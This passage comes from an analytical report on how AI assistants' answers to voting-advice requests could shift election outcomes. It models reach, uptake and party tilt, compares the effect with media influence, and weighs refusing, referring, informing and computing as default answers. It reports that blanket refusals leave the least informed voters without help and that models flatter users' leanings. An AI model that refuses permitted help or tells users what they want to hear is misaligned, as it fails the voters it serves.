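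These policy effects are close to the 21 points that Velez and colleagues found for one open conversation, and roughly ten times the gains of 1.4 and 2.1 points for the American presidential candidates. The studies differ in other ways too, but a policy effect would probably be far too high as an estimate of changed votes.

### How long the effects last

Chen, Kalla and Le measured opinions immediately after the conversation, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their main comparison with the debaters. Lin and colleagues followed up with their American participants. The two chatbots had each moved candidate preference by about 2.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and about 34% of that shift, or about 1 point, remained some 41 days later, according to the research notes.

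If the effect on stated votes faded at the same rate, the gains of 1.4 and 2.1 points would have shrunk to between 0.5 and 0.7 points after six weeks. The immediate figures are more relevant for people who ask an assistant just before they vote.

Evidence of changes in real behaviour is harder to find in this research. The best example is a donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. This shows that the effects extend beyond survey answers. But donating to a children's charity does not require anyone to give up a party they have supported for years, as changing a vote might.

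### Why the results do not carry over directly

Several features of these experiments make the effects look larger than they would be in a campaign. Participants were usually paid volunteers who had to finish a conversation on a subject researchers had chosen. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research on AI persuasion relies on such enforced exposure. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore separate two steps in persuasion. People must receive a message before they can accept it.

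Reach already accounts for most people never discussing politics with a chatbot, so lowering uptake for the same reason would count that limit twice. Uptake should reflect the difference in attention between a paid participant and a voter who skims the first lines of a reply, which the British VAA research suggests is large.

The experiments also leave out the rest of the campaign. Each participant heard from one chatbot, with no advertisement, friend or rival party to answer it. Politicians can also attack the assistant itself. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, which was instructed to persuade them of the view most economists hold. A short message saying that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced its effect by 28%, and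 participants who read the message argued back more. An assistant with a reputation for favouring one side might therefore have less influence on the other side's supporters, though it would still keep 72% of its effect if the result carried over to voting advice.

Some observers think the gap between experiments and reality is even wider. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that systems this persuasive should have left visible traces in real campaigns and that there is no evidence of any. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, makes the milder point that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. The lack of visible traces makes very large effects less likely, but an effect of a tenth of a percentage point on a party's vote could still exist, because no opinion poll or election result could reveal it.

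### Why a voter who asks may be easier to influence

Other differences point the opposite way. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. People are more guarded when they know this, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. A voter who asks an assistant which party suits her gets no such warning and may assume that the answer is neutral.

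She may also be less inclined to argue with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of taste, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. People care more about their politics than about when they exercise, so the difference could be smaller for votes.

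Uptake also depends on who asks. The experiments included many committed partisans, but someone certain of her vote has little reason to seek advice. If people who ask an assistant are more often undecided, their uptake could be higher than the average in a general sample. But some people will ask out of curiosity, or to see whether the assistant agrees with them, and their uptake will be close to zero.

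### The missing experiment

No published experiment has taken voters who wanted an assistant's advice, varied which party the assistant named, and followed those voters to a real vote. Studies of neutral chatbots did not vary the party, and persuasion studies used voters who had not asked for advice.

Such an experiment could use the near-ties that VAA researchers have studied. Before an election with several parties, researchers would recruit people who plan to ask an assistant how to vote, and record their views and intended votes. They would keep only those whose two best-matching parties are nearly tied and, for each person, pick one of the two at random. Half the participants would get a reply that compares both parties and names the chosen one as the better match. The other half would get the same comparison, but with neither party named as the better match. After the election, the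 researchers would compare how often people in each half had voted for the chosen party.

Both parties fit about equally well, so nobody would get bad advice, and the experiment would be easier to defend than one that deliberately misleads voters. It would also be realistic, since most of Gemini's mismatches in the German test stayed on the same side of politics. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 43% would require about 4,200 people in each half who report their vote. Adjusting for how they had planned to vote would reduce that number.

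A third group could get a comparison that recommends no party but gives one of them more space and more favourable facts. This would show how much influence remains if a company stops its assistant from recommending parties but leaves the slant in its answers.

### A range for uptake of assistant advice

Until someone runs such an experiment, a cautious estimate is that 3% of voters who ask an assistant and receive a recommendation change their vote as a result, with a range of 1% to 8%.

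The estimate starts from the 2% for VAAs because a VAA, like an assistant, tells people their closest match when they want to know it. A slightly higher figure is justified because an assistant can also explain and answer objections, and its users may question it less. In the before-and-after comparisons, candidates gained an average of about 4 points across the United States and Canada. Those chatbots were trying to persuade, which raises the figure, but their users knew this, which lowers it.

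The low estimate of 1% fits the results for the neutral chatbot, the American gains after six weeks of fading, and the bottom of the range for VAAs. The high estimate is slightly above the largest Canadian gain. It would apply to voters who ask shortly before they vote, have weak party loyalties and get a long, confident answer. It also allows for the possibility that current models are more persuasive than the 2024 and 2025 models, such as GPT-4o, that Lin and colleagues used.

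Like the range for VAAs, this estimate is a judgement, and the true figure could be close to zero. It also assumes that the assistant names a party or clearly puts one first, but outright recommendations were very rare in the Princeton audit. If a comparison leans towards a party without naming it as the choice, 1% is a safer assumption than 3%, because the voter still has to draw the conclusion herself.

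## Estimating how many votes a default could move

If a recommendation changes the vote of about 3% of the people who receive one, the number of votes a default could move depends on how many people ask, which assistants they use and how far those assistants' recommendations favor the same side.

### How many voters ask for advice

Surveys of how many people use AI for elections each counted something different, and their estimates for American adults run from 8% to 40%. The lowest figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey, reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). The highest comes from the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) and the Carter Center, and the Algorithms+Elections Project cites it without giving the question's wording. An October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, falls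 in between. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* cites a British figure, and AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) gives a Dutch one.

| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, US, October 2026 | Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| AP-NORC, US, October 2026 | Having used AI, or planning to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
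| NCoC and Carter Center, US, 2026 | Having used AI for election-related information | 40% |
| UK adults, 2026 | Having used a chatbot or AI search service to find information about the May elections | 20% |
| AlgoSoc, Netherlands, October 2025 | Being likely to ask a chatbot for advice on candidates, parties or election issues | 10% |

Only the Dutch question was about advice, and it asked what people expected to do. The others were about finding information. AP-NORC asked only about candidates and ballot issues, but the other three questions were broad enough to include people who wanted to know where and when to vote.

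A question about polling hours has the same right answer for supporters of every party. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested similar questions, such as how to register and where the nearest polling place is. On polling places, ChatGPT mentioned an official state election site in 88% of its answers, since it cannot match a voter's address to a precinct map. Such answers may help someone vote, or stop her from voting if they are wrong, but they don't match her with a party. Uptake is therefore zero among people who ask only these questions, and counting them in reach would inflate the estimate.

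Pew's survey of 5,273 adults is the most useful because it separates these purposes. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of those users wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, and 40% asked about registration, polling places or postal voting. About 3% of all adults (40% of 8%) therefore wanted suggestions on how to choose, give or take half a point for sampling error.

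Reach is a share of voters, though, and many adults don't vote. If half of adults voted, including all of the 3% who asked for suggestions, reach would be about 6%. The survey also ended on October 18, more than two weeks before election day, so it missed people who first asked after that. But some of the 3% may have wanted help thinking the choice through and never asked whom to vote for.

The other figures are less useful because they mix use with intentions. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found in the spring that 15% of American voters planned to get information from chatbots, nearly twice the share of adults who told Pew in October that they already did. The two polls sampled different groups, but the gap suggests that many people who plan to ask never do. The Dutch 10% may overstate use for the same reason. AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities, extrapolates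 it to 1.8 million people, which is a tenth of the whole population, including children. A tenth of the electorate would be about 1.3 million.

A reasonable range for reach is therefore 3% to 10%, with 5% as a middle figure. Reach will probably rise, since 17% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask, compared with 6% of those 55 and over. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 37% of 1,000 American adults surveyed in March 2026 said they would be comfortable using a chatbot to help them decide on a candidate. That is far more than the share who asked for suggestions in October, so discomfort alone does not explain why so few people ask.

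### Answers that voters did not ask a chatbot for

Many voters also read AI-written answers without opening a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults see such summaries at least sometimes, up from 65% in 2025. According to Anchor Change, Caucus AI found that 62% of voters planned to use Google Search to learn about candidates. Anchor Change argues that most of them will not think of the result as AI-generated.

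People who read AI summaries when they search for a candidate should not be counted in reach, because searching for a candidate's name is not asking for advice. But the group is so large that a very small effect on each reader could add up. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 60% of adults say they read AI summaries at the top of search results. If the same share of voters who search for candidates read these summaries, about 37% of all voters read one during a campaign. An uptake of 0.4% among them would change about as many votes as an uptake of 3% among the 5% who ask a chatbot for advice.

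Nobody has measured uptake for search summaries, and Google does not always show them for election searches. In early 2026 it replaced many of those summaries with plain lists of links. Google still sets defaults for a large audience, since it can switch summaries on or off for a whole topic, and it also runs Gemini.

### How use divides among providers

A tilt matters more in a widely used assistant. The best public figures on usage in the United States come from the same February 2026 Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues. The shares of adults who used each chatbot add up to 113%, but only 49% of adults used any chatbot, so the average user used more than two. The last column divides each share by 113 to give a rough market share.

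| Assistant | Adults who use it | Rough market share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 39% |
| Gemini | 24% | 21% |
| Copilot | 17% | 15% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 12% |
| Grok | 8% | 7% |
| Claude | 6% | 5% |

This method counts someone who opens Copilot once a month the same as someone who uses ChatGPT every hour, so it may understate ChatGPT's share. People who want voting advice may also choose different assistants from other users. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes three ordinary voters who used Claude to fill in their ballots and two who used ChatGPT. Five people found by a journalist can't show which assistants voters generally use, but a survey could, by asking people which assistant they consulted about their vote.

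Counting brands can also understate concentration, because two assistants may share a model, and an error in its training can affect both. Microsoft, for example, originally built Copilot on OpenAI's models.

### The calculation

With several providers, the estimate becomes

shift of party j = reach × uptake × Σₚ sₚ × tiltₚⱼ

where sₚ is provider p's share of the voters who ask, and tiltₚⱼ is its tilt toward party j. A voter who asks two assistants counts as half a voter for each. The formula assumes that people follow every assistant's advice equally often.

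The AfD's tilt comes from the German test of Gemini. Atkinson and Saproza give the party's share under the expert-based benchmark as 19% in their results and 20% in their conclusions, against 29% for Gemini. The tilt is therefore 9 or 10 points. The calculation uses 9 and assumes that every assistant shares this tilt, although Atkinson and Saproza tested only Gemini. Under that assumption, the sum over providers is 9 points, whatever their market shares.

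With a reach of 10% and an uptake of 5%, the AfD would gain

0.10 × 0.05 × 9 = 0.045 percentage points.

With a reach of 40% and an uptake of 20%, it would gain

0.40 × 0.20 × 9 = 0.72 percentage points.

The second result is 16 times the first, although the assistants and their tilt are the same. The next table shows these and three other combinations in votes, based on the roughly 49.6 million valid party votes in the 2025 German election.

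| Reach | Uptake | Gain for the AfD, in points | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 0.003 | 1,300 |
| 5% | 3% | 0.014 | 6,700 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.045 | 22,000 |
| 10% | 8% | 0.072 | 36,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.72 | 357,000 |

The last row shows what would happen if asking an assistant how to vote became about as common as using a VAA and voters relied on the answer much more. It is not a realistic estimate for a national election today, because its reach figure includes everyone who has used AI for election information, not only those who want to know how to vote, and its uptake figure is more than twice the highest value the persuasion experiments support.

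The middle rows are more plausible. In 2025 a seat in the Bundestag took roughly 68,000 votes, so a gain of 22,000 equals about a third of a seat. Germany has no survey of how many voters ask assistants for advice, so even these rows rely on usage figures from the Netherlands and the United States.

Refusals could make the figures much smaller. The uptake estimate applies to people who get a recommendation, and in the Princeton audit ChatGPT gave a recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers. At that rate, the estimate of 22,000 votes would fall to fewer than 100, not counting any effect of slanted comparisons. But voters can get around a refusal. One of the voters in the Inquirer article photographed a Los Angeles ballot and asked Claude who to vote for. Claude declined, so she asked it for links to respected progressive groups and for strategic options, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent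 mayor. A man in Georgia got ChatGPT to name the most libertarian candidate by telling it to go by their voting records. Estimates of reach should include everyone who ends up with a candidate's name, even if the assistant first refused.

### Several assistants with the same tilt

Suppose four companies each serve a quarter of the voters who ask, with reach at 10% and uptake at 5%.

| Tilt of each provider | Combined tilt | Shift in the party's vote |
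|---|---|---|
| +9, +9, +9, +9 | +9 | 0.045 points |
| +9, 0, 0, 0 | +2.25 | 0.011 points |
| +9, +9, −9, −9 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the market among four companies protects the election only if their assistants lean in different directions. If all four lean the same way, the effect on the vote is the same as if one company served everyone.

Equal and opposite tilts cancel completely only when the assistants have the same number of users. In the Convovo test, GPT mostly chose Democrats and Grok mostly chose Republicans. If both had a 9-point tilt in their public apps and the other assistants had none, the combined tilt at American market shares would still favor Democrats by about 3 points, because ChatGPT has more than five times as many users as Grok.

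In practice, nobody knows the tilts in advance. Suppose each company's tilt is an accident, equally likely to favour either side, with a typical size of σ. The typical size of the combined tilt is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) × H), where H = Σₚ sₚ².

H measures concentration. It is 1 for a monopoly, 0.25 for four equal companies, and about 0.24 for the American shares above, so the six American assistants offer about as much protection as four of equal size. The correlation ρ measures how similar the companies' errors are. With four equal companies, the typical combined tilt is half as large as a single company's if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but 92% as large if ρ is 0.8.

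The assistants' errors are probably highly correlated, because the companies train on much of the same public text and their assistants often find the same websites when they search. Before the Dutch election of 2025, the four assistants tested put one of the same two parties first in more than half of cases. Antitrust policy would do little about shared errors, since splitting ChatGPT into three companies would probably produce three assistants that make the same ones.

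Nobody controls an error that different companies' assistants share, so nobody can turn it toward another party a week before the vote. A single company that served every voter could do that with one change to its assistant's instructions. Concentration therefore matters most for deliberate changes, while shared training and sources matter most for accidental ones.

### When a small shift decides something

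A few thousand votes rarely change a national result, but they can decide whether a party near an electoral threshold enters parliament. In the official final result of the 2025 German election, the BSW won 4.98% of the party vote and missed the 5% threshold by about 9,500 votes. Those votes would have given it more than 30 seats and left the CDU/CSU and SPD, which formed a government with 328 of the 630 seats, just short of a majority.

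With 50 million voters and a tilt of 2 points, the required product of reach and uptake is

9,500 / (50,000,000 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0095, or about 1%.

A reach of 20% and an uptake of 5% would be enough, though these figures are only illustrative. No study has shown that assistants cost the BSW any votes in 2025, and no survey measured how many Germans asked one for advice. Atkinson and Saproza found that Gemini 3 Flash hardly ever recommended the BSW and recommended the AfD to a sizeable share of the BSW's expected supporters, but Google released that model after the election.

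Under the middle estimates, the effect would have been smaller than the margin. With a reach of 5% and an uptake of 3%, a 2-point tilt moves about 1,500 votes. An assistant that never recommended the BSW would have had a tilt of about −5 points relative to the votes cast, and the party would have lost about 3,700 votes. At a reach of 10%, it would have lost about 7,500, which is close to the margin but still below it. Moderate growth in reach could therefore make assistants matter to a party in this position.

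In the 2025 Dutch election, D66 beat the PVV to first place by less than a third of a percentage point. The Dutch test showed a tilt of 13 points toward the PVV, measured against the votes cast. With a reach of 10% and an uptake of 3%, that tilt would have added about 0.04 points to the PVV's vote. D66 would still have finished first even if it had lost the same amount.

Local elections may be more exposed, because many voters start with no preference. One Californian in the Inquirer article turned to Claude when he faced 61 candidates for governor and a list of lesser-known contests. Another voter had dozens of local races on her ballot. An uptake of 20% or even 50% would not be surprising for a school board seat, since voters would often otherwise guess or leave the line blank. With a reach of 5%, an uptake of 50% and a 9-point tilt, a candidate would gain about 0.2 points, or about 20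 votes out of 10,000. But each district has different candidates, so such gains would help one party across the country only if the assistant's errors consistently favored that party's candidates.

### Comparison with television, search and social media

Private companies influenced elections long before chatbots existed. Research on them distinguishes how much a company could change an election if it tried from how much it has actually changed one.

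Andrea Prat's *Media Power* (2018) defines a media organisation's power as its ability to make voters choose differently from how they would with unbiased reporting, and calculates an upper limit on that power. The limit depends largely on how voters divide their attention. A voter who follows four news sources equally gives each a quarter of her attention, so no single owner can mislead her about everything. By this measure, assistants still have little power in national campaigns, because most people also hear about the parties elsewhere. But a voter who asks only Claude about a school board race gives Anthropic all her attention for that decision.

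The formula can also give a rough upper limit. An assistant that recommended the AfD to every German who asked would have a tilt of about 80 points. With a reach of 5% and an uptake of 3%, the party would gain 0.12 points, or about 60,000 votes. The actual gain would be lower, because a Green voter is unlikely to accept such advice and users would soon notice the pattern. A company that wanted to avoid detection would need a much smaller tilt.

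The best evidence of influence on a real election comes from television. American cable companies added Fox News at different times, which allowed Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan to compare about 9,000 towns with and without the channel in *The Fox News Effect* (2007). They found that between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where Fox News had become available. Depending on how they measured the audience, Fox News had persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican.

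In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu estimated Fox News's effect on voting by using its position in the cable line-up, since people watch channels with low numbers more often. They estimated that without Fox News the Republican vote share would have been about half a percentage point lower in 2000 and more than 6 points lower in 2008. The larger figure relies more heavily on their model of who watches and who changes their mind.

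The lower end of the persuasion range for Fox is close to the uptake estimated for assistants. Fox had a larger effect on the vote mainly because it had a large audience and pushed nearly all of it the same way for months. An assistant with a 9-point tilt still gives most people the same recommendation an unbiased one would.

The best-known evidence of what a search engine company could do comes from *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015), in which Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson had more than 4,500 undecided voters in the United States and India research candidates on a mock search engine. Rankings that favoured one candidate raised that candidate's support by 20% or more. This increase is relative, so a 20% rise would take a candidate from 50 supporters out of 100 to 60. Many of the American participants were reading about an Australian election and knew little about the candidates,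 which makes people easier to influence. The study did not examine whether Google's rankings favoured anyone, so it is not evidence that a search engine has changed an election.

On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had clicked "I Voted". In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012), Robert Bond, Christopher Fariss and colleagues used public voting records to compare these users with others who saw no message. They found that the reminder raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points and estimated that it led to about 340,000 extra votes, most of them from friends of the people who saw it. A reminder without the pictures had no detectable effect.

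| Company or medium | Estimated effect | What the study shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 2000 | 0.4 to 0.7 points more for the Republicans where available | Influence on a real vote |
| Mock search engine | 20% or more extra support among undecided participants | What biased rankings could do |
| Facebook, 2010 | 0.39 points higher turnout among users who saw friends' pictures | Influence on real turnout, with no party favoured |
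| Assistants in Germany | About 0.014 points for the AfD | A calculation with assumed reach and uptake |

Facebook showed its reminder to nearly everyone, so the reminder had no obvious partisan aim. If Facebook had shown it only to supporters of one party, it could have gained that party votes without changing anyone's mind. An assistant could do the same by reminding only some users of the registration deadline. The formula leaves out selective reminders, and a test that only counts recommendations would miss them too.

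Persuasion experiments and profile tests show what assistants could do, but no study has shown that an assistant's tilt changed votes in a real election. The same is true of the search engines in Epstein and Robertson's study.

### Whether voters resist

The low estimates of reach already account for people's distrust of AI, which sceptics argue is too great for defaults to matter. In the Verasight survey, 63% of American adults were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to choose a candidate. Most of these people will not ask a chatbot for voting advice, so their distrust reduces the number of people a default reaches.

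Voters who ask AI about politics trust it more than those who don't. In a poll by Anchor Change and the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, 59% of voters who used AI for political information said they trusted the answers, and trust was much lower among the rest. Caucus AI found that the groups most likely to use chatbots for election information, including young, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, trusted them more than others. Resistance among non-users is therefore a poor guide to how users will react.

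Some users check the advice they get. One Maryland voter in the Inquirer article opened several of the links behind Claude's summaries before he filled in his ballot. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, discussed his school board choices with friends who followed local politics. Checks like these can catch a false statement about a candidate, but they can't catch a tilt toward one side, because it can't be seen in any single answer.

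Distrust could also affect the parties unequally. About half of the voters in the Rainey Center poll thought AI tools were biased, and 40% of that group thought the tools leaned liberal. If conservatives avoided assistants for that reason, left-leaning assistants would reach fewer of the people they might convert. The difference between the parties looks small so far. In the Verasight survey, 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were uncomfortable with a chatbot helping them choose a candidate.

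### Whether rivals respond

A party hurt by a tilt has a reason to counter it, and campaigns have already begun to try. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, strategists now publish more material online in formats that chatbots seem more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. If every party does this equally well, their efforts may largely cancel out.

They probably will not do it equally well. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the newspaper that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more prominent in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. A well-funded campaign can add to that advantage. Outsiders can also compete to be chatbots' sources, especially where news organisations have blocked AI companies from using their articles. According to Anchor Change, Forum AI found that about 15% of chatbot answers cited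 at least one foreign state-controlled outlet, rising to 35% for answers on foreign policy. Competition over sources might therefore replace one bias with another.

New web pages also have little effect on a tilt that comes from training or from a company's instructions. And a party has to notice a tilt before it can respond. Viewers and rival campaigns could see what Fox News broadcast every evening, but each answer from an assistant goes to one person. To distinguish a 22% share of recommendations from a fair 20%, a party would need about 3,000 independent answers from each assistant, and it would have to repeat the test whenever the company updated the model.

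### Whether the effect fades before the vote

In persuasion experiments, about two-thirds of the measured effect disappeared within six weeks, which is a strong objection to large estimates based on them. The objection is weaker for voting advice, because people often ask for it just before they vote, leaving little time for the effect to fade. Most of the voters in the Inquirer article had the ballot in front of them. One Californian finished his in less than half an hour with Claude's help, and the Maryland voter used its summary to fill his in on the spot.

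Postal voters can consult an assistant while they fill in their ballots. Where most people vote at a polling station, the delay between advice and vote is longer but may still be short. AlgoSoc cites research showing that many Dutch voters turn to voting advice tools only days before an election, and it expects people to use chatbots in the same way.

A survey in mid-October also misses people who first open an assistant on election morning, so it can underestimate reach. In a survey right after the vote, researchers could ask people whether they consulted an assistant, which one, how long before voting, and whether it named a party. The answers would replace most of the guesswork in the estimate of reach.

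## Choosing how an assistant should answer "Who should I vote for?"

A company has little control over how many voters ask its assistant for advice, but it can decide how the assistant responds. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations, or a few dozen at most. This doesn't contradict Pew's finding that about 3% of adults wanted such suggestions, because the 0.01% is a share of conversations rather than people, and someone who asks once during a campaign may have hundreds of other conversations.

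Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that requests for help choosing were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures than for prominent contests. The default therefore matters most in contests that voters know little about, which few voting advice applications cover.

### Four answers to the same voter

The German voter who wants a higher minimum wage and less immigration could get four kinds of answer in 2025. The wording below is invented, but the party positions are real. An assistant that refuses might write:

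> I can't advise you on how to vote. I'm happy to help with something else.

One that refers her elsewhere might write:

> I don't recommend parties, but the Wahl-O-Mat compares your views on 38 statements with the parties' own answers. Would you like the link?

One that informs without recommending might write:

> The SPD, the Greens, Die Linke and the BSW want a minimum wage of 15 euros. The CDU/CSU, the AfD and the BSW want much tighter limits on immigration. Which issue matters more to you, and what else do you care about?

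One that computes a match by a published method would first have to ask her for more answers. It might then write:

> By the Wahl-O-Mat's points system, you agree most with Party A (54 of 76 points, or 71%) and Party B (52 points, or 68%). Changing one answer could reverse that order. Here are the other parties' scores and every answer I counted.

| Default | Accuracy | Equal treatment of parties | Least informed voters | Discretion left to the company |
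|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No wrong matches, but no help | Equal if it refuses everyone alike | Lose the most | Which questions count as asking for advice |
| Refer | As good as the tool | As good as the tool | Gain if they finish the questionnaire | Which tool to name |
| Inform | Depends on the sources | Depends on what the answer stresses | Learn something, but must do the matching | Issues, facts, order and length |
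| Compute | High if the party answers are right | One formula for every party | Gain the most if they answer the questions | Which method to use, in public view |

The informative answer is less reserved than it looks. Only the BSW appears in both of its lists, and the voter may well read that as a recommendation. If the assistant had left the BSW out of one list, she would have had no obvious match and could not have learned why from the reply.

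### What refusal costs

Refusal is the easiest default to defend in public. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) rate refusal well for safety, clarity and fairness but poorly for usefulness and for users' control over what they learn. They add that a model that refuses one side's questions more often than the other's is biased overall, even if each refusal looks neutral.

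The best argument against refusing everyone is that it would deprive people who seldom use voting advice applications, and have few other sources of help, of the most help. Atkinson and Saproza found that Gemini's advice would have raised congruence 43% more for the German voters least interested in politics than for the most interested.

This argument supports giving such voters a match, but it doesn't require the model to choose the party by its own unstated method. Most of the gain came from the policy matching itself, which a published formula can also do.

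The advice that helped voters would also have hurt some parties. With other characteristics held equal, BSW voters gained about 10 points more congruence than CDU/CSU voters, which is like moving two steps closer to their party on an issue of the highest importance. Die Linke's voters gained almost as much. But Gemini hardly ever recommended BSW or Die Linke, so both parties would have lost much of their support if their voters had followed the advice that helped them on three issues. These voters also fell furthest short of the best available match. A more accurate tool would have served them better, and the two parties would have kept more of their voters.

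### Referring, informing and computing

Simon argues that companies should send voters to official election sites or trusted VAAs unless their own advice meets high standards of accuracy, consistency and transparency. A company that refers voters elsewhere doesn't have to match them with parties or candidates itself. But a referral helps only those who follow the link and finish the questionnaire, and the least interested voters are probably the most likely to give up. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, most participants stopped early, even though they were paid and there were only ten statements.

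Informing works for contests without a VAA, but it is vulnerable to flattery because models tend to give users arguments for what they already think. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether that distorts choices. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, ranging from investing money to supporting a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding.

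The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the opposite. The chatbot probably brought people closer because it still told them things they had overlooked. The effect shrank when Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more flattering.

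This result is encouraging for informative answers, although none of the decisions was a vote for a party. The experiment also measured only the distance between the two groups, which would stay the same if a chatbot pushed everyone the same way, so the result does not rule out a tilt toward one party.

Some voters get a fifth kind of answer, in which the model names a party without stating a method. In the Hungarian test, such answers were unstable, and ChatGPT and Gemini ranked parties despite their own disclaimers. An honest disclaimer would have to warn that asking again might produce a different recommendation, and few people would want advice that came with that warning.

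Where a reliable voting advice application (VAA) exists, the best default is for the assistant to use it to compute the voter's match and to show any near-ties. If a voter won't answer 38 statements, the assistant can still provide information and a link. Where no VAA exists, the assistant should give information from the candidates' own documents and say that it has no sound way to compute a match. The company then has more discretion over the answers in the small contests where people most often ask for help, so those answers need the closest checks.

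When an assistant computes a voter's match with the parties, influence shifts to the people who choose the questionnaire's statements. If every assistant in Germany used the Wahl-O-Mat, the choice of its 38 statements would affect far more voters than it does now, but outsiders could inspect that influence. In the Netherlands, an assistant could run both StemWijzer and Kieskompas and tell the voter when their results differ.

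### Four meanings of "neutral"

People who call for a neutral assistant may want different things. One is equal refusal, where nobody gets a recommendation. Another is equal depth and tone, so that a question about the Greens gets as careful an answer as one about the AfD. A third is that the assistant correctly matches every profile to a party. A fourth is that it recommends parties in proportion to some benchmark, such as their share of the vote.

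Correct matching and proportional recommendations can conflict even with three parties and 100 voters.

| Party | Voters it matches best | Recommendations if every match is correct | Recommendations in proportion to the last vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Party B is the best match for only 30 people. An assistant that recommends B 40 times, in proportion to its vote, must send at least 10 people to B whom another party suits better. An assistant that matches everyone correctly gives B 10 fewer recommendations than its vote would justify, so B's supporters can call it biased. Supporters of A can make the same complaint about the proportional assistant.

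The conflict disappears if the benchmark is the number of voters each party matches best. But an assistant can meet that benchmark and still give bad advice. It could send ten of A's voters to B and ten of B's to A, and every party's tilt would be zero. A company that reports only tilt could therefore hide many bad matches, so it should also publish its hit rate for each party.

Equal depth can conflict with accuracy in a similar way. If one candidate has published a detailed housing plan and the other a single sentence, an assistant that describes both at equal length must either leave out details of the first or pad the second.

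*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and argued that the three could not all be achieved at once. For an assistant, a neutral procedure might be a published formula, a neutral aim means that the company does not try to help any party, and a neutral effect means that no party gains or loses. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible. A refusal to answer, for example, can have a neutral aim and still hurt a new party whose potential supporters have nowhere else to hear about it.

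### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible for any AI system. No point between left and right is neutral, because moderate views are political views too. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Outsiders can't see a company's intentions, and nobody can trace all the effects of an answer. A model's replies also vary, so a model that is neutral on average can still be slanted in a particular conversation.

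They reply, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They describe eight ways to approximate it, from refusing a question to labelling a biased answer as biased. Each has drawbacks. Presenting every reasonable view, for example, makes answers long, requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and can make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one.

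The argument that political neutrality is impossible is strongest for questions of opinion, such as whether taxes should rise. It is weaker for voting advice, because matching a voter with a party requires only the parties' positions and a stated rule, not a midpoint between left and right. Choosing the rule is still political, but once a company publishes the rule, anyone can measure how far the assistant departs from it.

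That makes "approximately neutral" a usable standard, within limits. The choice of statements alone can move a party's share of the advice by several percentage points. A company that promised a tilt of less than one point under a single questionnaire would therefore be claiming more precision than the benchmark has. A better approach would be to test the assistant against several defensible benchmarks and look for parties it favors under all of them, or disfavors under all of them.

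### How companies test for even-handedness

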